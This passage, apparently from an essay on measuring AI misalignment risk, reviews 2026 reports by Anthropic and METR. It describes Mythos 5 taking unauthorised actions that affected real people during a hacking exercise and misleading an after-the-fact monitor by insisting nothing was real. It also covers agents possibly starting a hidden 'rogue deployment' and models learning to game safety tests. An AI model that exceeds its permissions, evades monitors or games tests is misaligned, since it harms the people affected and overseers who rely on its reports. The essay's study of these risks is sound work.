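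Unlike the lists of famous blunders, this evidence also includes totals, so we can calculate rates. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents, which involved seven runs, or one in 69 million. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, or about one in five. The institute had given the model a hacking exercise and deliberately left it connected to the internet, whereas only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed even a possible sign of a connection. Even with direct evidence, the rate depends on which runs are counted, but researchers can change the conditions and repeat the test. When Anthropic built a simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely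 harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

There is less evidence about whether resistance would fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour. A monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that nothing was real misled the monitor too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people's knowledge. METR thinks it plausible that agents in use at AI developers could have started a very small one, and that they had a motive to do so. That would be a very small step towards a takeover, but the claim is specific and concerns existing systems, so other investigators could examine and dispute it.

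Anthropic's case for safety combines several such claims. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings.

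METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low. Less reassuringly, they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

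If they are right, the absence of a catastrophe in 2026 is weak evidence about later years, because companies are working hard to remove the limits that kept the risk low. Anyone reassured by it would repeat Harrington's mistake of generalising from one uranium experiment. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

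The methods behind these judgements are still crude. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and that a model may do well on a safety test because it learned to game the test in training. She finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. But she reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents, so some developers have at least begun to respond to warning signs from AI systems.
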